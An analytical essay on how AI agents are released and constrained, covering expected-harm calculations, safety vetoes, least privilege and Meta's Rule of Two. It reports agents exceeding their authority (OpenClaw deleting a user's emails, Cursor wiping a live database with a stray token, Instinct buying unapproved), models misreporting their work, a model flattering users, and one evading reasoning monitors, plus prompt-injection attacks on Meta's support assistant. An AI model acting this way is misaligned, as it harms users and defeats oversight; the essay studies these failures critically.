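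There have been signs of improvement since then. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes data from more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs in August 2026. Success rates on the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken versions sooner. The figures come from CircleCI, which sells the service that performs these runs. They measure whether code passes its tests, so they would miss a fault that nobody wrote a test for.

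### Working out the expected harm

A simple calculation shows when quick repair is enough. Expected harm is the average harm to anticipate before anyone knows how a release will turn out:

*Expected harm = faults per user per day × users exposed × days until the fix × harm per fault*

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent has a million users and sometimes records appointments an hour later than they are. One user in 100 gets a wrong entry each day, and each wrong entry does 50 cents' worth of harm. If the company fixes the fault after two days, the total harm is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 2 × $0.50, or $10,000.

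Suppose another agent sends a summary of the user's private messages to the wrong contact during setup. This happens to one user in 1,000, only on the first day, and each disclosure does $5,000 of harm. If all million users set up the agent on launch day, the harm is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 1 × $5,000, or $5 million.

| Invented example | Wrong appointments | Disclosed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per user per day | 0.01 | 0.001, on the first day only |
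| Users exposed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm per fault | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Total harm if fixed after 2 days | $10,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Total harm if fixed after 30 days | $150,000 | $5,000,000 |

A faster fix makes a fifteenfold difference to the calendar fault, and the company may also be able to correct the wrong entries afterwards. It makes no difference to the disclosure, because all the misdirected messages reached the wrong person on the first day. Jason Aten's complaint about Muse was somewhat similar. Once the agent had synced his messages, a fix could protect other users, but it was too late to prevent the agent from accessing his.

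If the agent is worth five cents a day to each user, a 30-day review before launch also costs users $1.5 million in lost benefits. That is far more than it is worth to prevent the calendar fault. Preventing the disclosure would justify the cost if the company knew that the fault causing it was there and that the review would find it.

But the company does not know this before launch. If only one launch in ten has a fault like the disclosure, the expected harm from releasing immediately is $500,000, and the month-long review costs three times what it could save. This is the best argument for releasing early rather than putting every launch through a long review.

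A smaller first release does better than either option. Suppose the company gives the agent to 10,000 people for a week before releasing it to everyone else. The other 990,000 lose about $350,000 in benefits by waiting. If the fault exists, it affects ten people instead of 1,000, so the expected harm is only $5,000. The total expected loss is about $355,000, compared with $500,000 for immediate release, provided that the company discovers the fault during that week and fixes it before the wider release.

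A total in dollars also doesn't show who gains and who is harmed. With immediate release, a million people each gain five cents a day, while 1,000 people may each suffer $5,000 of harm. Someone could accept every figure and still think this is a bad trade-off.

### Whether anyone notices the fault

The number of days in the calculation includes the time before anyone notices the fault, because the repair cannot begin until then. People quickly report an agent that logs them out or sends them a stranger's bank balance, but they have no reason to report a permission that works silently. The Meta employee who posted that her agent could read her Signal notifications found out only because Muse reminded her to answer her sister.

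Muse had been on sale for ten weeks when Reuters published its tests of Signal messages. Even if Meta's engineers could have changed the permission quickly, users had already had it for those ten weeks.

Developers can also estimate how a model will behave with real users before releasing it. OpenAI researchers have developed a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes anonymised conversations from an earlier model and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a test on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the frequency of a problem changed significantly between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. For one of the four models, GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions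 before they could see how the model behaved in real use.

This weakens the claim that only release reveals faults, though it depends on data from earlier releases. Replaying a conversation is easier than replaying an agent's work in someone's mailbox, where each action changes what the agent sees next. A reviewer can find an excessive permission without release or replay, by reading the permission list.

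### Which harms a company can repair

Software companies can repair code quickly, as Meta did when it removed the flaw in Muse's Mac app within a day. They can also make up for some harm they can't reverse, for instance by paying a customer back if an agent books a non-refundable flat.

A quick correction can't restore lost privacy. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* mentions that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI can fix the leak, apologise and perhaps pay compensation, but it can't make anyone who saw the images forget them.

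This suggests a narrower rule than "release and fix". A company can reasonably find faults through live use if it can reverse or pay for them. It needs much stronger evidence before it exposes people to faults it can't repair, even if they seem unlikely.

### People who did not agree to the risk

An early statement by OpenAI adds to iterative deployment the condition that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops. Release gives people experience to base their opinions on. But taking part in a discussion about AI doesn't mean agreeing to let an unfinished agent read one's messages.

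Someone who installs an agent has chosen to use it, though they might not accept its permissions if they understood them. The people who write to that user haven't made that choice. The Meta employee's sister sent a message on Signal, which people often choose for its privacy, and had no way of knowing that Muse might read it. The buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard had not agreed to take part in an experiment either.

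### Smaller releases and willing testers

Supporters of early release can fairly answer much of this by noting that a company doesn't have to start with the whole public. Before a staged rollout, it can test the product on its own employees, as Meta did with Muse, and on volunteers who know that it is unfinished. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations and GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. OpenAI also accepts that some future models may need to stay in constrained settings or with trusted users.

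The practice predates the current debate. Miles Brundage, who took part in the release of GPT-2, objected to OpenAI's later account of it. He considered the caution justified at the time and entirely consistent with iterative deployment.

Small releases are a good answer to the objection about how many people are affected, and opt-in testing is a partial answer to the objection about consent. Volunteers can read a plain list of what the agent can see, use a spare account, and leave if the experience is bad. The company also gets better information from people who are looking for faults.

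A small trial can still miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a release to a million people would then affect about ten of them. A company can accept that risk more easily if the fault books a wrong appointment than if it reveals private information. Volunteers also cannot consent for everyone who has sent them a message, so the early stages of a trial would need test accounts or correspondents who have also agreed to take part.

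## The case for giving safety staff power to stop a release

A staged rollout protects people only if someone is willing to halt it. Product managers or senior executives usually make that decision, and they have good reasons to want the product released. Some critics of the industry think safety staff should make it, at least sometimes.

Supporters argue that someone outside the product line needs a veto because companies reward product managers for shipping things that people use. Safety staff spend their days trying to make a model misbehave, so they tend to see some dangers earlier. But if they can only advise, the company tends to put the launch date ahead of their advice.

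Even sensible product managers can together expose a company to much more risk than any one of them accepted. Suppose a launch carries a 1% risk of a serious privacy failure. A manager who sees only that launch might accept the risk to avoid missing the release date. But if the company accepts the same risk at 50 launches, it has about a 40% chance of at least one such failure (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395).

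### Two resignations from OpenAI

Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to the "superalignment" team that he led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, but journalists later reported that the team never received it.

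David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, ran the team that writes its public safety documents, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of major models. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believed it needed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

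Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI and its rivals still operate too much like start-ups for systems this dangerous. He added that an outsider might imagine OpenAI's safety setup to be more robust than it is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes the interview at length in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* to support a much more drastic remedy than Robinson's.

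In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), an NPR interview, Robinson said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots, but that agents act in the world and need far more backup. He compared the backup he has in mind to that of commercial flights, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster. He wants governments to expect that standard.

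Robinson told Klein he was a writer, not a scientist, so he is a better witness to how OpenAI works than to how dangerous its models are. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he joined in 2023 as a sceptic about catastrophic risk and came to think he could not rule it out. OpenAI responded to his essay by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

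Leike complained about priorities and Robinson about missing safeguards, but neither man asked for a veto in these remarks. A veto is one way to supply the redundancy Robinson wants, because a second person would also have to make a mistake before a bad release went out.

### What investigators recommended after Columbia

The clearest model for such a veto comes from spaceflight. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage, but shuttle managers did not pursue the request. The wing failed on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

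The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures. Because the shuttles kept coming home, managers came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. They were also working towards a launch date of 19 February 2004 for a part of the International Space Station, and NASA headquarters had given staff a screensaver that counted down to it.

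Engineers who worried about the space shuttle's wing had to prove it was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. The safety staff in the meetings said little, and they depended on the programme for much of their funding.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would control the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, run its own hazard analysis and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Shuttle managers would still control their schedule and budget, but they could no longer relax a safety requirement to protect either.

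One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. But the programme also changed how the Navy designs and builds submarines, so we can't attribute that record to its separate safety authority alone.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were still concerned that foam could damage it. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't show who was right.

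Even after Columbia, NASA's most senior safety official had no true veto. But the two officials formally refused their approval at a meeting, which Columbia's engineers never got the chance to do, and Griffin had to make the decision in his own name and explain it.

An AI company's equivalent of a technical requirement might be a rule that a restaurant-booking assistant can't read notifications. A product manager who wanted an exception would have to persuade someone with no stake in the launch date.

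The comparison with NASA assumes that the company has requirements to enforce. NASA had a written rule about foam, while AI companies are still working out what their rules should be. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that AI could easily take decades to reach risk management as mature as nuclear power's. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments now and keep revising them. Safety staff could still hold a veto under this approach, but they would have to rely on judgement much more than a shuttle inspector did.

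### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in April 2025, when it was about to update GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It released the update on 25 April. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

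OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and those with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI considered withholding the update because of these reports but decided to launch it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

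The testers had noticed a real problem, which supports the claim that such people see problems early. But they had not identified it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The A/B test was a poor substitute for such a test because most people like flattery. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the A/B results over the testers' "vibe checks".

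This case is weaker support for a veto than it first appears. By OpenAI's account, the company overrode its testers because the data looked favourable, not because it had a deadline to meet. A safety officer with a veto would have had to block an update to one of the world's most popular products because a few colleagues had a bad feeling about it, and many would have let it through.

The burden of proof probably mattered more than the testers' lack of a veto. Like the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing, the testers needed evidence of a problem before anyone would act. If the product team had needed to show that the update was no more sycophantic than the previous version, the lack of a sycophancy test would have been a reason to wait.

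OpenAI later moved some way in this direction. The journalist Carl Franzen reported that the company had made hallucination, deception, reliability and personality possible grounds for blocking a launch, and had accepted that numbers alone are not always the best way to judge a model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Deception came up again on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation or on telling the user what work it had done.

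TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had requested and acted without permission. It also misreported what it had and had not done more often than its predecessor did. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model tried to use outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. In an agent with access to someone's email, inaccurate reports make unauthorized actions more harmful, because users can't undo actions they don't know about.

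Jain's staff had a useful baseline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. A month later, reviewers could tell executives that the new model had got worse at something measurable, which is much easier to act on than a report that it seems "slightly off".

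InfoCity reported that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is unclear who made it. Management has the final say under the Preparedness Framework, so executives probably decided, with safety staff advising them. If so, the episode is evidence against the premise that deadlines always override safety advice, because OpenAI gave up a launch that was perhaps only weeks away, apparently without safety staff needing a veto.

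However, OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be cautious that week. CBS News noted that the company had disclosed another incident involving its models only days before, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed a call to slow the industry down, and that AI executives were to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been embarrassing. The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do when it was under less scrutiny and a rival was about to launch.

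The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra did not stop OpenAI from launching dots, the product that connects a model to people's accounts, the following day with GPT-6 Astra. ITPro reported that OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, although most of the recent incidents had happened during internal evaluations. A power to stop releases may leave a company free to use the same model in-house.

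In August OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that this may have been the first public case of a leading AI developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. The pause followed the July incident, which staff had warned about, so it is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to failures than that it listens to early advice.

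OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to reuse its base for later models and to study the causes of its faults. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that involved agents' work, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives a missing file as an example and reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

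GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly back to the old standard on most tests, but it was still worse in one respect at telling users what had happened, and that kind of problem was part of the reason for withholding 6.1. Failing to mention an obstacle to users is arguably less serious than falsely claiming to have done something, and OpenAI did disclose the problem. But without a public pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the requirement that 6.1 failed or whether OpenAI relaxed it.

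The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. This also complicates the argument for a veto, since reviewers need to know when to refuse a release.

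### How OpenAI and Meta have changed the role

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up its safety teams. It dissolved the superalignment team when Leike and Sutskever left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most tasks, and only about 16 remained. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to The Next Web.

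The people in charge have changed as often. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo's timeline. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reported three more departures in 2026: Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems; and Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment. Some turnover is normal where rivals compete for staff, but a new safety officer will find it harder to refuse a launch than one the executives have known for years.

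When Heidecke left, OpenAI merged its safety work with its research. The stated aim was to give safety a "more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This could well help, because a safety researcher who is present when a team decides how to train a model can prevent faults that a final reviewer would find only after training.

It is also close to the opposite of what the Columbia board recommended. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a minor website's summary of a report in The Information, safety staff had already started reporting to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. If that is right, their boss is also responsible for how quickly the company produces better models.

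Board oversight looks more independent. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, recently joined the company's board, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. In November OpenAI also said it had introduced safety cases, an engineering term for written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Columbia board wanted.

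OpenAI's framework, which these bodies oversee, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The people with the most power over a release therefore have little formal reason to look at an agent's permissions.

In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had examined new features for risks such as invasions of privacy and harm to children, and product teams needed their approval to launch. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

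Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. This is a reasonable way to use scarce reviewers if Meta correctly identifies which decisions are low-risk. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that most product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

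It is unclear which kind of review Muse went through, but its notification access shows how a questionnaire can fail. A team that thinks of notifications as a source of reminders could honestly answer no when asked whether the agent reads private messages from other apps, even though notifications can contain those messages.

### Objections to a veto

A veto can create a queue. The surveys of software teams linked outside approval of every change with slower releases. Suppose five reviewers can each complete two reviews a week and product teams submit 40 changes a week. The backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 120 within a month, which gives managers a strong argument for abolishing the veto. If reviewers see only the changes that give an agent a new kind of access, and there are six of those a week, the five reviewers can keep up.

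Even a well-run process takes time and computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing for OpenAI's stricter controls in August at 20% during development, and warned that customers would wait longer for new agents. Those controls are for the most capable models, and reading a list of permissions takes much less time and computing.

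Product teams may also stop thinking about safety once another department makes the final decision. An engineer who expects a reviewer to catch mistakes has less reason to look for them, and the reviewer doesn't know the product as well. To avoid this, safety staff could require the team itself to list and justify every permission the agent has, and refuse the release if the list is incomplete.

The objection about management is harder to answer, because a company that grants a veto can take it back. Executives rarely need to do so openly. They can cut the safety team's budget, change whom it reports to or appoint someone more agreeable. Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" don't fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A safety officer whom such an executive can dismiss might hesitate to refuse a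 launch, even if the executive would have accepted the refusal.

A board can protect a safety officer only if the board has real power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, which it had the formal authority to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Supporters of a veto can borrow from the Columbia board. A committee of outside directors could appoint the veto-holder, set their budget and have the sole right to dismiss them. Executives could still overrule safety objections, as Griffin did in 2006, but whoever did so would have to explain the decision in writing, and the safety officer would keep the job.

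Safety staff also make mistakes, and giving them a veto means their mistakes keep good products from people. In an invented example, five out of 100 launches have a serious fault, and reviewers stop 80% of the faulty launches but also 10% of the sound ones. On average they stop four faulty launches and 9.5 sound ones, so about 70% of their refusals are wrong.

Such a veto would still do more good than harm if a faulty launch were more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a needless delay (9.5 ÷ 4). Leaking private messages would easily be that harmful, but entering the wrong time for a dentist's appointment probably would not.

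Reviewers may lean towards refusing releases, because people will blame them for a harmful release but hardly anyone will notice what users lost during a delay. They may also push developers towards the fault Jain calls laziness, by rewarding a model that gives up whenever it is unsure of its authority. A company could require reviewers to state what evidence would reverse each refusal, and have the refusal lapse after a fixed time unless the reviewer renews it. This would discourage habitual refusals, but a reviewer with only an uneasy feeling, like OpenAI's testers in 2025, would struggle to name that evidence.

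A veto also does nothing about a risk that its holder never examines. A safety officer at Meta who judged Muse only by the model's behavior could have approved it without checking its access to Android notifications.

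## The case for limiting what an agent can reach

Security engineers plan for cases where a reviewer misses a problem and the model misbehaves. They work out what the agent could do then, and remove any access it doesn't need. On this view, the safety of a person's mail shouldn't depend on the model following instructions or on a committee's judgement. If the mail service refuses an agent's request to delete messages, they aren't deleted, whatever the reason for the request.

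In the Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Georgia Tech security researcher Veronica Rivera compared using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list". She said the agent's helpfulness and risk both depend on which keys it gets. Better training and clearer instructions can improve how an agent carries out its tasks, but security engineers would rather start by limiting what it can access.

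### Least privilege and safe defaults

The idea is much older than AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out several principles for designing secure systems, including least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. Limiting access this way limits the damage from an accident or error, even one nobody predicted.

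Applying the rule takes more thought than choosing which apps to connect. Ana's agent was looking for a free evening, so it needed her calendar and not her email, but it didn't need the whole calendar. It needed only a list of her busy hours over the next two weeks, without the names of her appointments or any power to change them, and its access could have ended once it found an evening.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. They reasoned that when a designer forgets to grant a permission, something stops working and a user complains, whereas forgetting to forbid one breaks nothing and may go unnoticed for years. The Straits Times reported that Muse had access to Android notifications by default, which was a mistake of the second kind.

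Another of their principles was that protection should match the user's own idea of what is being protected. The two didn't match when Matt Robb used Muse to sell a keyboard. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Robb explained after his posts spread that he had in fact given Muse permission to share his address. Muse had drafted a message that included the pickup address, and he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He thought Muse would check with him again, but it sent the message to everyone who made an offer.

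That makes the disclosure of his address look more like a mistake in how much access the agent was given than overreach by the agent, although he says he never agreed to the sale. If the agent had been allowed to send only one message to one buyer, it could not have disclosed the address to everyone else. Jason Aten made a similar point about the messages Muse copied from his Mac. David Singleton, a Meta executive, replied that message syncing is opt-in. Aten was sure he had not opted in, but said that even if he had clicked something by accident, a design that surprises people this way is still bad.

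### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm by using a legitimate permission for the wrong person. Norm Hardy, a programmer, described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company's compiler, a program that turns source code into software, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

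The compiler had permission to access that file, but the user did not. The compiler could not distinguish the authority it held for its own work from the authority of the person giving it instructions. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

In May 2026, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House account, by getting Meta's AI support assistant to use its account-recovery powers for them. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* reports that Meta responded the same evening by disabling the assistant's ability to change email addresses and reset passwords. When Meta needed a reliable fix quickly, it removed the access instead of trying to make the assistant harder to fool.

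Checking that a program has a valid key does not prevent this, because the deputy's key is always valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to verify on whose behalf an agent acts as well as whether it can sign in. A personal agent could easily be confused in this way, because it has its owner's authority over a mailbox and spends the day reading text that strangers have written.

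### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed a way to limit this danger in October 2025, ten months before it released Muse. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the premise that prompt injection is an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until developers can reliably detect it, the rule says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy input, such as email from strangers or web pages.
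- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work on its own. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should use some other reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. An attacker sends a spam message telling the bot to collect its owner's private mail and forward it. To obey, the bot must read the spam (A), open the private mail (B) and send a message (C), so removing any one of these stops the attack. The developer could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new.

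The rule is attractive because it works even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, welcomed the rule as a hard boundary and remarked that only months earlier AI companies had still been suggesting they could fix prompt injection.

However, a general personal assistant needs all three properties even for ordinary errands. To answer an invitation from a new acquaintance, it has to read the stranger's message, look at its owner's calendar and send a reply. Developers can split some errands between sessions. One session could read Ana's calendar and produce only a date, a time and the number of guests. A second session, with no access to her accounts, could then search restaurant websites and make the booking. An attacker's web page could mislead the second session, but that session would contain very little private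 information to steal.

This works less well when the agent must decide for itself what to do. Meta acknowledged that background processes fit the rule badly, because interrupting a person for approval may be disruptive or ineffective. Muse is roughly this kind of agent, since it can start conversations between sessions. It relies on Sentinel for supervision, so the rule's protection depends on how well Sentinel decides and how closely the user pays attention.

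The Rule of Two also covers only part of the problem. One of Meta's permitted designs, a coding agent that reads only trusted data but can change live systems (B and C), could still do a lot of damage by mistake. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule doesn't sufficiently address, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

### Summer Yue's mailbox

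In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it deleted hundreds of her emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac to shut it down.

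The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox. Yue says her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room. She believes her instruction got lost in the process.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes the agent as telling Yue afterwards that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That fits poorly with her explanation, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Yue wanted suggestions, so the agent needed only to read her mail. Read-only access would have protected the messages whether the model had lost the instruction or ignored it.

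OpenClaw apologised and said it had saved a rule to its memory that it must get approval first. The rule is another instruction to the model, the kind of safeguard that had just failed.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

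The agent had been working on a routine problem in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system that developers use for testing. According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, the agent encountered a credential that didn't match, decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and found a token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage website domains, but Railway gave every token full powers, so this one could also delete the live database. Railway kept the backups in the same place as the database.

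A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion. So would a Railway rule requiring a second confirmation or a delay before anyone could delete a live database, and Railway has since added delays. Separate backups would have made the deletion much less serious. PocketOS recovered its data after an outage of more than 30 hours.

PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, but Railway offered no way to limit the token's permissions. Even a careful customer can apply least privilege only as far as its suppliers allow. As this case also shows, an agent's access scope includes any key it can find, so a list of its intended tools may understate that scope.

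### Instinct and its users' mail

Instinct, a start-up's personal assistant that people contact through a messaging app, has had several smaller failures. In August 2026 Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, disconnected it from her Google account. Three hours later it summarised some of her emails, according to AI Incident Database's *Instinct*. The disconnection seems to have worked, since the last stored email predated it, but Instinct had kept searchable copies of earlier messages. Google could cancel the token but could not delete those copies. A limit on storage would have prevented this: the assistant could fetch messages when it needs them and keep nothing, or delete its copies when the user disconnects.

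Instinct also reportedly took a login code from a user's mail. Many services email login codes and password-reset links, so an agent with read-only access to a mailbox may be able to get into accounts that the user never connected. A mail connection that withheld these messages would close this route, as would signing in with a passkey, which stays on the user's device and involves no emailed code.

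Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* reports that Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, asked Instinct to show her alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but the agent bought a bikini anyway. Benning thinks this happened because Instinct asks for approval of card payments and this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the company tied its limit to a payment method when users cared about spending.

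Mint also describes a failure in another company's agent, Grok Bot. Shane Mac, a start-up's chief executive, gave one of his agents read-only access to his bank accounts and kept a separate one for his work chat. The first agent confused two chat groups with similar names and still posted his balances where his employees could see them. Read-only access protected his money, but protecting his privacy would have required making the agent with bank access unable to post to the work chat.

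### How often agents exceed their authority

These cases show that overreach happens. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often agents do it when they get the chance. The researchers, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, used 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions to build 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work. Each task specified what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would exceed the user's authorisation.

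In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The study counts this as both a completed task and a breach of authority.

The researchers ran every task with four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3), each in three kinds of agent software and at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort.

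How often a combination overstepped did not correlate with how many tasks it completed, so more capable agents were no safer in this respect. Extra reasoning did not help overall either, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under hidden malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6% in matched pairs of tasks). The Rule of Two guards against attackers, so an agent that follows it could still overstep when no attacker is involved.

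The 19.2% doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use. The researchers built the tasks around situations where agents had already gone wrong, so the everyday rate is probably lower. But they counted only the breaches they had specified in advance, and they used short tasks, whereas Yue's agent failed when a job became long.

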